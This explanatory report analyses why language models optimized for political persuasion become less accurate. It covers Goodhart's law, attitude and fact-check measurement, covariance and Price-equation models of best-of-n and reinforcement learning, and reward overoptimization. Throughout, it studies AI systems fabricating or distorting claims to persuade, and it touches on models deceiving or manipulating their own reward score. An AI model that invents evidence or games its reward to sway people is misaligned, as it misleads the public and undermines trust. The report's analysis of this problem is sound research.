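# Goodhart's law and the loss of accuracy in language models trained to persuade

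## The claim, and how persuasion and accuracy are measured

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can shift people's political attitudes in conversation, and researchers have found several ways to make the shift larger. Those methods have also tended to make the models less accurate, meaning that a larger share of their factual claims are false.

A common explanation for this pattern is Goodhart's law. Applied to persuasion, it has four steps.

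1. Researchers measure how far people's attitudes moved.
2. They pick replies, or change the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output), so as to raise that measurement.
3. Whether a reply is true does not enter the score.
4. Accuracy falls.

Steps 1 to 3 describe a set-up, which anyone can check by reading how the researchers built it. Step 4 doesn't follow from them. A score that doesn't measure truth doesn't measure the number of commas in a reply either, and that alone is no reason to expect fewer commas. Step 4 also requires something that connects a higher score with lower accuracy, and identifying that connection is the hard part of the subject.

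### Goodhart's law

The law bears the name of Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985. In a 1975 article on monetary policy he remarked that an observed statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. Monetary targets show the problem. A central bank notices that the money supply and spending move together, and decides to steer spending by steering the money supply. Banks and borrowers adapt to the policy, and the old relation stops holding. The wording most people quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997. (The credit is murky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, trace the modern formulation to Hoskin in 1996 and many of the key ideas to Campbell in 1969.)

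In machine learning, the measure is a proxy for what someone wants, and the pressure comes from an optimization procedure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) treats the law as a question of when strong optimization breaks the initial correlation between the proxy and the true goal. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses a narrower sense, in which optimizing the proxy improves behaviour up to some threshold and then makes it worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found this pattern in their experiments, where the proxy score kept rising while performance on the real objective peaked and then declined. *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds the caveat that the "real objective" was itself a fixed model standing in for human judgement.

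The quantity that isn't optimized doesn't always decline, though. *Better Call Reward* (2026) reports on a legal reasoning model whose proxy reward depended on surface features of its text. Over roughly 15,000 reward calculations, the smoothed proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed flat near zero. The paper treats this as Goodhart's law too, although the outcome is milder than the one in step 4. If persuasion worked the same way, a model would grow more persuasive and stay about as accurate as before.

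Persuasion also fits the law a little awkwardly. Goodhart's law needs a goal for the proxy to stand in for, and when the proxy is attitude change, that goal depends on who is running the system. If a campaign only wants to change voters' minds, attitude change is the goal itself, and the campaign doesn't care if accuracy drops. The law applies once the goal is something like persuading people with true claims, because attitude change doesn't measure whether the claims are true.

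### Measuring attitude change

The most detailed measurements come from Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, published in *Science* in 2025. They ran three experiments in the United Kingdom with 19 language models and 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. One position the models had to defend, for example, was that the UK should build housing on low-quality parts of the green belt (the protected land around its cities), such as scrubland and car parks, even if this adds to urban sprawl.

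For example, a chatbot might try to persuade a participant of this. The numbers here are invented, but the procedure is real. Before the conversation, she rates on a 0–100 scale whether she supports the policy, whether it would be a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. She answers 40, 70 and 50. The researchers reverse the "bad idea" item, so that 70 becomes 30, and average the three to get 40. She then talks for two to ten turns with the chatbot, which has instructions to persuade her without disclosing that goal. Afterwards she answers the same three questions with 55, 55 and 56, which average to 52 after the reversal, 12 points higher than before.

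Some of those 12 points may have nothing to do with the model's arguments, because people also shift their answers when they are careless with the slider or have simply had ten minutes to think about car parks. So a control group answers the same questions before and after a conversation on a harmless topic, such as cats and dogs or working from home. The persuasive effect is the difference in average final attitude between the people who talked with the persuading model and the control group, adjusted for where everyone started. If those who talked with the model average 58 and the control group averages 49, the effect is 9 points.

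Participants may guess what the experimenters hope to see and answer accordingly. A control group can't remove this bias, because only participants who have just heard an argument know which way the experimenters want their opinions to move. The bias matters less in comparisons between two persuading models, where both groups have heard an argument for the same side. The rest of this report relies mostly on those comparisons.

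All three questions on the scale concern the policy, and none concerns the facts about the green belt. This omission matters for the Goodhart explanation because participants produce the same data whether a sound statistic or an invented one moved them 12 points.

### Measuring accuracy

To measure accuracy, Hackenburg and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, list the fact-checkable claims in every message from the persuading models. It had to leave out very obvious statements and rewrite each claim so that it could stand alone, keeping any place, date or source, because a claim like "the proposal would help your area" is too vague to check. A version of GPT-4o with web search then rated every claim from 0 (completely inaccurate) to 100 (completely accurate), citing its sources. A claim that scored above 50 counted as accurate.

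Suppose the chatbot tells our participant that green belt covers about an eighth of England, that a survey of councils found room on it for a million homes, and that rents fell in a city that released similar land. If the claims receive ratings of 95, 20 and 65, two of the three count as accurate, and the conversation scores 67%. The researchers average these scores over all conversations except those with no checkable claims.

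Accuracy is the share of claims that are true, so it can fall while the number of true claims rises. A conversation with 10 claims, 2 of them false, gives the listener 8 true claims and scores 80%. One with 25 claims, 8 of them false, gives the listener 17 true claims but scores only 68%. The percentages don't show whether the second listener is worse informed. They also don't measure selective argument, so a chatbot that recited only the accurate facts favouring development would score 100%.

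Hackenburg and colleagues tested their AI fact-checker by hiring two professionals to check 198 messages. The professionals' average scores correlated with the automated ones at 0.87 for the number of claims and 0.84 for accuracy. That is good agreement, but all 198 messages came from a single version of GPT-4o before any persuasion optimization, so it may not carry over to the optimized models. The fact-checking prompt also offered no way to mark a claim as unverifiable. A true claim about an obscure survey of one council's scrubland might get a low rating just because a web search doesn't find the survey. If persuasion optimization pushes models towards obscure specifics, measured accuracy could fall somewhat further than real accuracy. Nothing suggests that this explains the whole drop, but it is a reason not to rely on small differences in measured accuracy.

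We also can't tell from a low rating how the false claim arose. If the survey of councils doesn't exist and no evidence given to the model supports it, the claim is a fabrication, whether or not the model in any sense recognizes this. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026) concludes that fabrication can arise from both deception and hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent falsehoods without intent to mislead.

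### From measurement to model

Researchers use the attitude measurement in several ways, and the differences between them matter for the rest of the argument.

Testing replies on people is slow and expensive, and researchers can't show a participant a dozen versions of the next reply and measure her attitude after each one. They therefore train a reward model, a second model that predicts the outcome they want to raise, and use it to score candidate replies. Hackenburg and colleagues built theirs by training GPT-4o on 56,283 persuasive conversations. They cut each conversation into partial ones (the first turn, the first two turns, and so on) and trained the model to predict from each part how persuasive the whole conversation would be. To prevent overfitting, they also trained it to predict other things, such as the participant's next message and how much she would say she had enjoyed or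 learned from the conversation. None of these tasks involved checking whether anything was true. Using a reward model also creates another Goodhart problem, because its score is only a prediction of attitude change, and a reply can score well because of errors in that prediction.

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-n selection. Suppose our participant objects that building on car parks today will lead to building on meadows tomorrow. The chatbot drafts 12 replies (20 in the last of the UK experiments). One explains planning rules, another tells a story about a young family, and another cites the non-existent survey. The reward model scores them all, and she sees only the highest-scoring one. The process repeats when she sends her next message.

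Best-of-n selection doesn't change the chatbot. Without the reward model, it would go back to sending its first draft. Selection can also only send drafts that the chatbot writes. If the chatbot would invent a survey in one reply out of a thousand, a batch of 12 drafts has only about a 1% chance of containing an invented survey. Hackenburg and colleagues classify best-of-n selection as "persuasion post-training". The term can obscure this point, because the training changed the model that scores the replies, not the one that writes them.

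Supervised fine-tuning changes the model itself, adjusting its weights so that it imitates chosen examples. In the UK experiments, the researchers used the attitude measurements to choose those examples. They first discarded conversations from the models that had persuaded least. For the rest, they predicted each participant's final attitude from her initial attitude, the issue, her demographics and a few other characteristics, and kept the quarter of conversations in which people ended furthest above the prediction. If people like our participant typically end at 47 and she ended at 52, her conversation scores 5 points. The training set contained 9,270 conversations.

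This method is imprecise because one person's 5-point change may owe more to her mood than to anything the chatbot wrote, and imitation copies the whole conversation, including the parts that had no effect on her. Imitation also copies the accuracy of the source, so fine-tuning on persuasive conversations could raise or lower accuracy, depending on who wrote them.

Reinforcement learning also changes the weights, but it works from the model's own attempts. The model writes a reply and receives a reward, and training then adjusts the weights slightly to make well-rewarded replies more likely. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. When the reward depends only on how far the audience's beliefs shifted, this is called outcome-only reinforcement learning. The audience is often another language model playing the listener, because few researchers can afford that many human conversations. *Understanding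 and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* reports, in terms close to step 3, that the reward favours strategies that go with larger belief shifts, whether or not those strategies are acceptable.

Reinforcement learning updates the model repeatedly, so a rare reply can become its usual answer after enough rounds. If the one-in-a-thousand reply with the invented survey earns a high reward, the next version of the model produces it slightly more often, which gives it more chances to earn reward again. Best-of-n selection has no such feedback, since every batch of drafts comes from the same unchanged model.

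A drop in accuracy therefore supports different inferences under the two kinds of method. With best-of-n selection, the drop must come from the choice among drafts or from how earlier choices steered the conversation. Training can also reduce accuracy because the same weights produce persuasive phrasing and factual recall. Adjusting them to improve persuasion may impair recall, even if false replies never earned a higher reward than true ones.

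### The open question

If the optimized chatbot cites its non-existent survey more often than the original did, there are at least three possible explanations. First, an invented survey may persuade people more than the real evidence it replaces, because its numbers can be made more convincing. Second, people may respond to detailed, plentiful information whether or not it is true, and a model that has to supply more of it gets more of it wrong. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body whose researchers worked on the UK experiments, suggests something similar in *How do AI models persuade?*, a summary for general readers. It says that a model that keeps adding claims may run out of facts it reliably gets right. AISI also stresses that the findings do not imply that inaccurate claims persuade better than accurate ones. Third, the survey may add nothing to the chatbot's persuasiveness,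 and may appear more often because training disturbed the model's grasp of the facts while the score included nothing to preserve it.

An attitude score and an accuracy percentage could look the same whether persuasion optimization rewards falsehood itself, rewards something else that is correlated with falsehood, or only fails to penalize falsehood.

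## What optimizing one quantity does to another that goes unmeasured

When nobody scores truth, accuracy can fall, rise or stay put. Which of these happens depends on the covariance between score and accuracy across the replies that the chatbot might send. (Covariance is the average product of two quantities' deviations from their means. It is positive when the two tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low.)

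### The covariance result

Suppose the chatbot has only three possible replies, each equally likely, to the participant who objects that building on car parks today will lead to building on meadows tomorrow. The first explains planning rules, is 90% accurate and scores 0 with the reward model. The second cites house prices, is 80% accurate and scores 1. The third relies on the non-existent survey, is 40% accurate and also scores 1. The chatbot's mean accuracy is 70%.

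We can model optimization by multiplying the probability of each reply by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reply's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the optimization, and then rescaling the probabilities so that they sum to one. At $\beta = 0$, the probabilities don't change. At $\beta = 1$, the two replies that score 1 are about 2.7 times as likely as the planning reply, and mean accuracy drops to 64.7%.

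The general case takes two lines. Write $\pi(y)$ for the original probability of reply $y$ and $a(y)$ for its accuracy. Mean accuracy after reweighting is

$$A(\beta) = \frac{\sum_y \pi(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}\, a(y)}{\sum_y \pi(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}.$$

Differentiating with respect to $\beta$ multiplies each term, above and below the line, by $r(y)$. The quotient rule then gives

$$A'(\beta) = \mathbb{E}_\beta[r a] - \mathbb{E}_\beta[r]\,\mathbb{E}_\beta[a] = \mathrm{Cov}_\beta(r, a),$$

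where the subscript means that the averages use the reweighted probabilities. In the example, accuracy falls at a rate of 6.7 points per unit of $\beta$ at the start and 3.9 points by $\beta = 1$. The fall slows because the planning reply has become rarer, which leaves less accuracy to select away.

If the planning reply were instead 70% accurate and the house-price reply 100%, the two replies that score 1 would average 70%, the same as the one that scores 0. The covariance would be zero, and mean accuracy would stay at 70% however large $\beta$ got, even though the chatbot would cite the non-existent survey more and more often. So leaving truth out of the score isn't enough to lower accuracy, at least when optimization only selects among replies.

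*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves this identity for any bounded feature of a reply. The paper is about sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's mistaken belief, but the algebra is the same for false claims. If every reply is either true or false, and a share $p$ of them is false, the covariance between reward and falsehood equals $p(1-p)$ times the difference in mean reward between false and true replies. Weak selection therefore has very little effect on the share of false replies from a chatbot that writes one false reply in a thousand. The same reward difference has about 160 times the effect if a fifth of the chatbot's replies are false.

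The covariance between persuasiveness and accuracy has to be measured across replies to the same message, because optimization selects among those replies. A correlation across finished conversations also reflects differences between topics. If the chatbot knows more about housing than about fishing quotas, and people's views on housing are also easier to change, that correlation could be positive even if the less accurate drafts scored higher on persuasion within every conversation.

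The identity is true by algebra, but whether a reward difference measured on one set of answers predicts the effect of selection on another has to be tested. Shapira and colleagues did this with factual questions into which they had planted a user's mistaken belief. For each question, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the agreeing answers had the higher mean reward. They then ran best-of-n selection on replies from a different model. As n grew, agreement with the mistake rose on the questions where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. This is decent support for using mean rewards as a guide, although the first model's answers weren't ordinary drafts, because the researchers had instructed it to agree or disagree.

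### Reinforcement learning and the Price equation

The factor $e^{\beta r}$ looks arbitrary. It comes from a standard way of setting up reinforcement learning, in which the model earns reward and pays a penalty for drifting away from its original behaviour:

$$\max_{q}\; \mathbb{E}_{q}[r] - \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi).$$

Here $q$ is the new distribution over replies, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\log(q/\pi)$ over replies drawn from $q$. It is zero when $q$ equals $\pi$, and it is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. The solution is $\pi(y)e^{\beta r(y)}$, rescaled to sum to 1. A larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty, so the solution favours high-scoring replies more strongly.

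A KL penalty can help accuracy by limiting how far the model moves in any direction, but it penalizes a drift towards invented surveys as much as an equally large drift towards shorter sentences. A stricter penalty amounts to stopping at a smaller $\beta$ on the same path.

The ideal solution also assumes a learner that can set the probability of each reply separately. Real training changes weights that all replies share, and Shapira and colleagues note that practical algorithms only approximate it.

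An equation from evolutionary biology has room for the side effects of changing shared weights. In 1970 George Price showed that the change in a population's average trait splits into two parts:

$$\Delta \bar{a} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(w, a)}{\bar{w}} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[w\,\Delta a]}{\bar{w}}.$$

In biology, $w$ is the number of offspring, $a$ is a trait, and $\Delta a$ is the difference in that trait between offspring and parent. The covariance term measures selection, and the other term measures imperfect copying. For replies, $w = e^{\beta r}$. If selection only changes how often each reply appears, every $\Delta a$ is zero, and the covariance term gives the total change in accuracy at a given $\beta$.

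Supervised fine-tuning on the most persuasive conversations involves both selection, in choosing the conversations, and copying, in imitating them. A model can easily learn to cite precise figures without learning the right ones. When this happens, accuracy falls through the copying term, even if the chosen conversations were as accurate as the discarded ones. Erosion belongs in this term. Best-of-n selection has no copying term within a single turn, since each draft is sent exactly as the chatbot wrote it, so it is the simplest case to calculate.

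### Best-of-n selection, with numbers

Suppose a draft scores higher than a fraction $u$ of everything the chatbot might have written. Best-of-$n$ selection picks it from a batch of $n$ if the other $n-1$ drafts all score lower, which happens with probability $u^{n-1}$. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of each reply by $nu^{n-1}$ and changes mean accuracy by $n\,\mathrm{Cov}(a, u^{n-1})$, where $a$ is a reply's accuracy. Shapira and colleagues derive this result, which is exact if ties are ignored and doesn't assume an idealized learner.

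To get numbers out of it, assume that scores follow a normal distribution and that expected accuracy changes linearly with the score. The change is then

$$\Delta A = \rho\,\sigma\,e(n),$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between score and accuracy, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of accuracy across drafts, and $e(n)$ is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. The best of 12 drafts scores about 1.63 standard deviations above the average draft, and the best of 20 about 1.87.

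Suppose the accuracy of drafts has a standard deviation of 30 points, which is reasonable because a reply with three claims can only score 0, 33, 67 or 100%. For accuracy to fall by 2.2 points at n = 12, as it did under best-of-n selection in the UK experiments, the correlation has to be −2.2 / (30 × 1.63), or about −0.045. The table uses that correlation for different values of n. The calculation and table are only illustrative, because the standard deviation and the correlation are assumptions.

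| Drafts per turn (n) | $e(n)$ | Change in accuracy, in points | KL divergence, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | −0.8 | 0.19 |
| 12 | 1.63 | −2.2 | 1.57 |
| 20 | 1.87 | −2.5 | 2.05 |
| 100 | 2.51 | −3.4 | 3.62 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | −4.4 | 5.91 |

With a correlation of −0.045, accuracy would account for only about 0.2% of the variation in scores, and a researcher would need nearly 4,000 independent drafts to have an 80% chance of detecting the relation directly. Someone could read a few hundred drafts and their scores, see no connection with accuracy, and still end up with a less accurate chatbot. A drop in accuracy of this size is therefore poor evidence that the reward model gives much higher scores to inaccurate drafts.

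The last column contains $\log n - (n-1)/n$, the usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n selection. The formula is exact if the chatbot never writes the same reply twice and no two scores tie. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that it is an upper bound when replies can repeat. The divergence also accumulates over a conversation, because each selected reply affects what the participant says next and therefore what the chatbot responds to. Ten turns of best-of-12 selection can add up to 15.7 nats.

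A KL budget is a poor guide to the loss of accuracy unless the correlation between reward and accuracy is also known. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves that selection within a budget of K nats can raise a normally distributed reward by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. The inequality behind the proof also applies to other quantities, and to falls as well as rises. With $\sigma$ = 30 and K = 1.57, the budget for best-of-12 selection, accuracy could fall by up to 53 points in a single turn. Deliberately choosing the least accurate of 12 drafts would lower it by 49. The 53-point limit is more than twenty times as large as the 2.2-point fall, which is small because the correlation is weak.

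### When false replies are only more variable

The linear formula doesn't show a case that is important for persuasion. False replies might persuade no better than true ones on average and still be selected as the most persuasive, because their persuasiveness varies more. For example, an invented survey can fit the participant's objection perfectly, or it can sound so convenient that she stops listening.

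Suppose 20% of the drafts are false. Scores for true and false drafts are both normally distributed with a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 1 for true drafts and 1.3 for false ones. About 5.5% of the true drafts and about 10.9% of the false ones score above 1.6, so false drafts make up 33% of the drafts above that score.

The covariance between score and falsehood is zero here before any optimization. Reweighting by $e^{\beta r}$ moves each group's mean score by $\beta$ times its variance, to $\beta$ for the true drafts and $1.69\beta$ for the false ones, so the gap between them grows with $\beta$. The false share rises from 20% to 26% at $\beta = 1$ and 50% at $\beta = 2$. Under best-of-n selection, choosing the better of two drafts leaves the false share at exactly 20%, because both score distributions are symmetric around the same mean. Choosing the best of 12 raises it to about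 29%.

Before this chatbot is optimized, its false replies are no more persuasive than its true ones, but that doesn't mean selecting replies for persuasiveness is safe.

Unequal spread can also favour true replies. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which weak optimization increases the unwanted behaviour and strong optimization reduces it. In a version of this case for persuasion, every false reply scores 1, while true replies score 0 nine times out of ten and 5 the rest of the time. False replies have the higher mean, 1 against 0.5, so their share rises at first. It returns to its starting level by about $\beta = 0.3$, and beyond that the few true replies that score 5 come to dominate. Results at one level of optimization therefore can't establish whether the share of false replies will rise or fall at another, although here too anyone who knew the full distribution of scores could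 predict it.

How much the goal itself can suffer also depends on the upper tail of the distribution. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a measure that equals the goal plus a random discrepancy. The damage is slight when the discrepancy is normally distributed, but when it follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. Persuasion scores may not have such tails. But choosing the best of 12 drafts per message samples little of the tail, so its results provide little evidence about training that optimizes much harder.

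### Competition for a limited resource

Economics offers one possible explanation for why the covariance would be negative. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied a worker who divides effort between tasks when the employer can measure only some of them. A familiar example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores. If effort on one task makes effort on another harder, stronger incentives for the measured task pull effort away from the unmeasured one. If it makes the other task easier, a bonus for one can improve both.

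*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models an optimizer with an incomplete goal. A person cares about several attributes of the world, but the optimizer's objective includes only some of them. A constraint limits which combinations of attributes are possible, and raising any attribute leaves less room to raise the others. As long as an omitted attribute is above its minimum, the optimizer can lower it a little and use the freed room to raise an attribute in its objective. So if the optimizer settles on a state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum there.

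"Consequences of Misaligned AI" gives the example of a content recommender. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement. With illustrative starting values of 1, 1, 7 and 7, the total value to the designer is 16. As the optimizer increases the first two attributes at the expense of the last two, the total rises to 20, when all four equal 5, and then falls to about 14, when diversity and well-being reach zero. The early improvement is real, so an observer who stopped watching at 20 would have seen nothing wrong.

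The designer loses only 2 points from start to finish because this illustration sets the minimum at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the loss can be arbitrarily large under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable (formally, the feasible states above any given level of utility must form a compact set). Second, at least one unmentioned attribute must have a low enough minimum.

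Accuracy and persuasiveness may compete for space in a reply, since a qualification takes up room that another argument could have used. They may also conflict when suitable facts are scarce. If no true survey answers the objection about meadows, the chatbot can stay accurate only by giving up the most convincing evidence. Both explanations are plausible, but the trade-off is an assumption of the model. If the most persuasive 200 words on car parks happen to be true, the chatbot gains nothing by giving up accuracy.

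The theorem also concerns an optimizer that fully maximizes its objective. Taken literally, it implies that accuracy falls to its minimum, and a fall of 2.2 points is well short of that. Choosing among 12 drafts doesn't exhaust the possibilities, and most drafts are far from the limit of what a chatbot could write. Some are better informed than others, which can make them both more accurate and more persuasive. The covariance could then be positive among ordinary drafts and turn negative only when stronger optimization has used up the easy improvements, in which case accuracy would rise at first and fall later.

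### Variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) sorts the ways in which optimizing a metric can become useless or harmful into four types: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Optimizing for persuasion can involve all four.

Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a high score also selects for noise in the score. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height is only imperfectly correlated with ability, so the tallest people will, on average, be less exceptional at basketball than they are in height. If a reward model's score is the true attitude change plus independent normal noise with the same variance, the winning draft delivers on average half of its predicted advantage. The real effect still rises with the score, and noise unrelated to accuracy can't lower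 accuracy.

In extremal Goodhart, the relation between proxy and goal differs between the highest scorers and ordinary cases. The example with the more variable false drafts fits here, because a typical draft's score doesn't indicate whether the draft is true, but a very high score suggests it is false. *Embedded Agency* treats this type as harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because behaviour changes sharply as optimization gets stronger.

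Causal Goodhart begins with a correlation that doesn't reflect cause and effect. Perhaps well-informed replies persuade people and also tend to contain many figures. A reward model trained on such conversations can then give high scores for figures. Selecting replies by that score produces more figures without more knowledge behind them, and the participant may be no more convinced than before.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a system that manipulates its own score. Reinforcement learning gives a system more opportunity to do this than best-of-n selection, which gives the chatbot no feedback. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton set this type aside because they judged their GPT-3-series models too weak for it. They warned that their results might not hold for more capable systems.

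In the simplest covariance case, less accurate drafts consistently tend to score higher. This doesn't fit neatly into any of the four types of Goodhart's law, because the proxy can measure attitude change perfectly, with no noise, no odd behaviour at the extremes and no manipulation. If the goal is attitude change plus some weight on accuracy, optimizing attitude change may even advance that goal overall while making the chatbot less truthful.

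### Two gaps between the score and honest persuasion

Most measurements of Goodhart effects in language models concern errors in the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* is the classic case. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters played the part of the humans. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller reward models on the labels, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized against the small models and watched the large one's score. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's score followed

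$$R = d(\alpha - \beta' d) \quad \text{for best-of-n selection,} \qquad R = d(\alpha - \beta' \log d) \quad \text{for reinforcement learning.}$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta'$ are fitted separately for each method, and $\beta'$ is unrelated to the $\beta$ above. The second term in both formulas produces the eventual decline. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it at n = 60,000, which is a better test than fitting a formula to data already collected. Larger reward models generally gave higher peaks, as did more training data. Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n selection for the same improvement, so 2 nats of one isn't comparable with 2 nats of the other.

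*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) extended these curves to methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. The reinforcement-learning formula also fit these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the standard. Aouad and colleagues added the amount of data, which the 2022 formulas had left out. In their experiments, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from up to 300,000 comparisons supplied by a 70-billion-parameter model. The real gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\min(\log M, K)}$, where M is the number of comparisons and K the KL budget, and this form explained 97–99% of the variation. Doubling the comparisons therefore adds only about 0.7 nats to the KL budget they can support.

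A rough calculation suggests that best-of-12 selection stays within that budget. If each of the 56,283 conversations behind the UK reward model counts as a comparison, and only 1% of them bear on any given message, the data support a budget of about log 563, or 6.3 nats. One turn of best-of-12 selection uses 1.57 nats. But the 1% is a guess and the UK data consisted of noisy attitude ratings, so this is weak evidence.

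These curves show how far a reward model's score diverges from the judgements it was trained to predict. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* describes the mismatch between those judgements and what people really intend as a separate source of overoptimization that its set-up doesn't capture. Persuasion has the same two gaps, since the reward model's score can diverge from real attitude change, and attitude change can diverge from honest persuasion.

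Both can lower accuracy. Split the score $\hat{r}$ into the real attitude change $t$ that a reply would cause and the reward model's error $\varepsilon$. Then

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat{r}, a) = \mathrm{Cov}(t, a) + \mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon, a).$$

If the reward model overrates replies full of dubious statistics, $\mathrm{Cov}(\varepsilon, a)$ is negative, and the chatbot becomes less accurate without becoming more persuasive. Researchers can detect this by measuring the attitudes of people who talk with the optimized chatbot, and can reduce it by collecting new feedback and retraining the reward model. The 2022 researchers calculated that doing this in k rounds would add $\beta' d \log k$ to the final score, if the fitted constants stayed the same in every round.

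Collecting more attitude data does not remove $\mathrm{Cov}(t, a)$, because the data contain no information about truth. A better reward model can even reduce accuracy further. Suppose the score correlates at 0.3 with real attitude change, real attitude change correlates at −0.15 with accuracy, and the score's errors are unrelated to both. The score then correlates with accuracy at 0.3 × −0.15 = −0.045, which lowers accuracy by 2.2 points at n = 12. With a perfect reward model, the correlation becomes −0.15. The chatbot then picks the most persuasive of the 12 drafts, and its accuracy falls by 7.3 points.

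## Three ways accuracy could fall, and what each predicts

The remedy depends on why the less accurate drafts score higher, which a negative covariance between score and accuracy doesn't explain. If the chatbot earns reward for replies full of figures and gets many of them wrong, a reliable source of figures would help. It would help much less if people find the invented figures more convincing than the real ones.

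### Selection of and selection for

Biologists face a similar problem when two traits spread together. The philosopher Elliott Sober illustrated it in his 1984 book *The Nature of Selection* with a toy that sorts balls by size. Only the smallest balls fit through the holes. If all the smallest balls are green, only green balls reach the bottom, although their colour didn't help them get through. In Sober's terms, there was selection *of* green balls and selection *for* small size.

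Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, defines selection for a trait as meaning that having the trait causes organisms to survive and reproduce better. Selection of a trait means only that organisms with it are fitter on average than those without it.

Jerry Fodor and Massimo Piattelli-Palmarini argued that natural selection can't distinguish between traits that always occur together, such as the heart's pumping of blood and its thumping noise. Sober replies in *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (2010) that the difference is an ordinary causal one, which experiments can reveal. A biologist could muffle the noise and let the heart pump, or stop the pumping and keep the noise, and see which change harms the animal.

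In direct selection, training rewards false claims because their false content is more persuasive than the truth. Suppose a real survey found that 52% of councils have room for new homes on low-quality green belt, and the chatbot invents a survey that puts the figure at 81%. If the invented figure changes the participant's view more than the real one would have, the chatbot gets extra reward because the figure is false.

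In correlated selection, training reinforces falsehoods that accompany a persuasive feature, even though being false doesn't make them more persuasive. Suppose a chatbot writes "a survey of 214 councils" instead of "a survey of councils", and is rewarded because the precise number makes the survey more convincing. The survey really covered 187 councils, and "187" would have worked just as well, but the reward reinforces the error along with the precision.

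Erosion lowers accuracy without any selection of falsehoods. The same weights produce both phrasing and facts, so after thousands of updates that reward persuasive phrasing, the chatbot starts to confuse the green belt around London with the one around Manchester, even though the wrong figure is no more persuasive than the right one. Direct and correlated selection, by contrast, both belong to the covariance term of the Price equation.

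All three can happen in one training run, and erosion can make selection worse. The same difference in reward has little effect when one draft in a thousand is false, but a much larger effect once erosion has made false drafts common.

Testing for direct selection means comparing false claims with the true claims the chatbot could have made in their place, because listeners don't respond to falsity itself. A participant who hears "81%" reacts the same way whether a survey found that figure or the chatbot made it up. Making figures up helps because it gives the chatbot a wider choice. How much wider depends on what the chatbot knows. If it had known of a real survey with a figure of 81%, inventing one would have gained it nothing. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* makes a related point about reinforcement learning. When the reward covers only belief change,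 training can favour whichever high-scoring behaviours are easiest to discover, and inventing a survey may be easier than finding an equally convincing true argument.

### The liar and the bullshitter

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt, in *On Bullshit*, describes two kinds of speaker who resemble these cases. A liar must think he knows the truth, and he designs a particular falsehood to fit with the truths around it in someone's beliefs. A bullshitter says whatever suits his purpose without regard to whether it is true, though some of it may happen to be. Most people treat the fact that a statement is false as at least a weak reason not to make it, but the bullshitter doesn't treat it as a reason for or against. Stokke and Fallis (2025), in *Bullshitters and Ordinary Liars*, call this attitude alethic indifference, from the Greek word for truth.

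Direct selection tends to produce claims like the liar's, which appear where the truth would have helped least, as when there is no real survey to rebut the objection about meadows. Correlated selection produces claims more like the bullshitter's. Frankfurt thinks that people can't avoid bullshit when they have to talk about things they don't understand, and a chatbot rewarded for detail is often in that position. Its errors should appear wherever its knowledge is limited, even where they don't help its argument. If an optimized chatbot often understates how many homes a site could hold while arguing for building there, direct selection is a poor explanation for those errors.

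Erosion resembles the long-term effect that Frankfurt attributes to bullshitting. Someone who bullshits too much may lose the habit of paying attention to how things are. Lying doesn't make a person unfit to tell the truth in the same way, because a liar still keeps track of it.

These comparisons concern the pattern of a chatbot's claims, not its state of mind. A false figure earns the same reward whether or not the chatbot learned the right one, so direct selection can reward hallucination as readily as deception. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* includes a test that asks a model whether it recognizes its own fabrications. The test helps to tell deception from hallucination, but it can't show whether the fabrications earned more reward than true claims would have.

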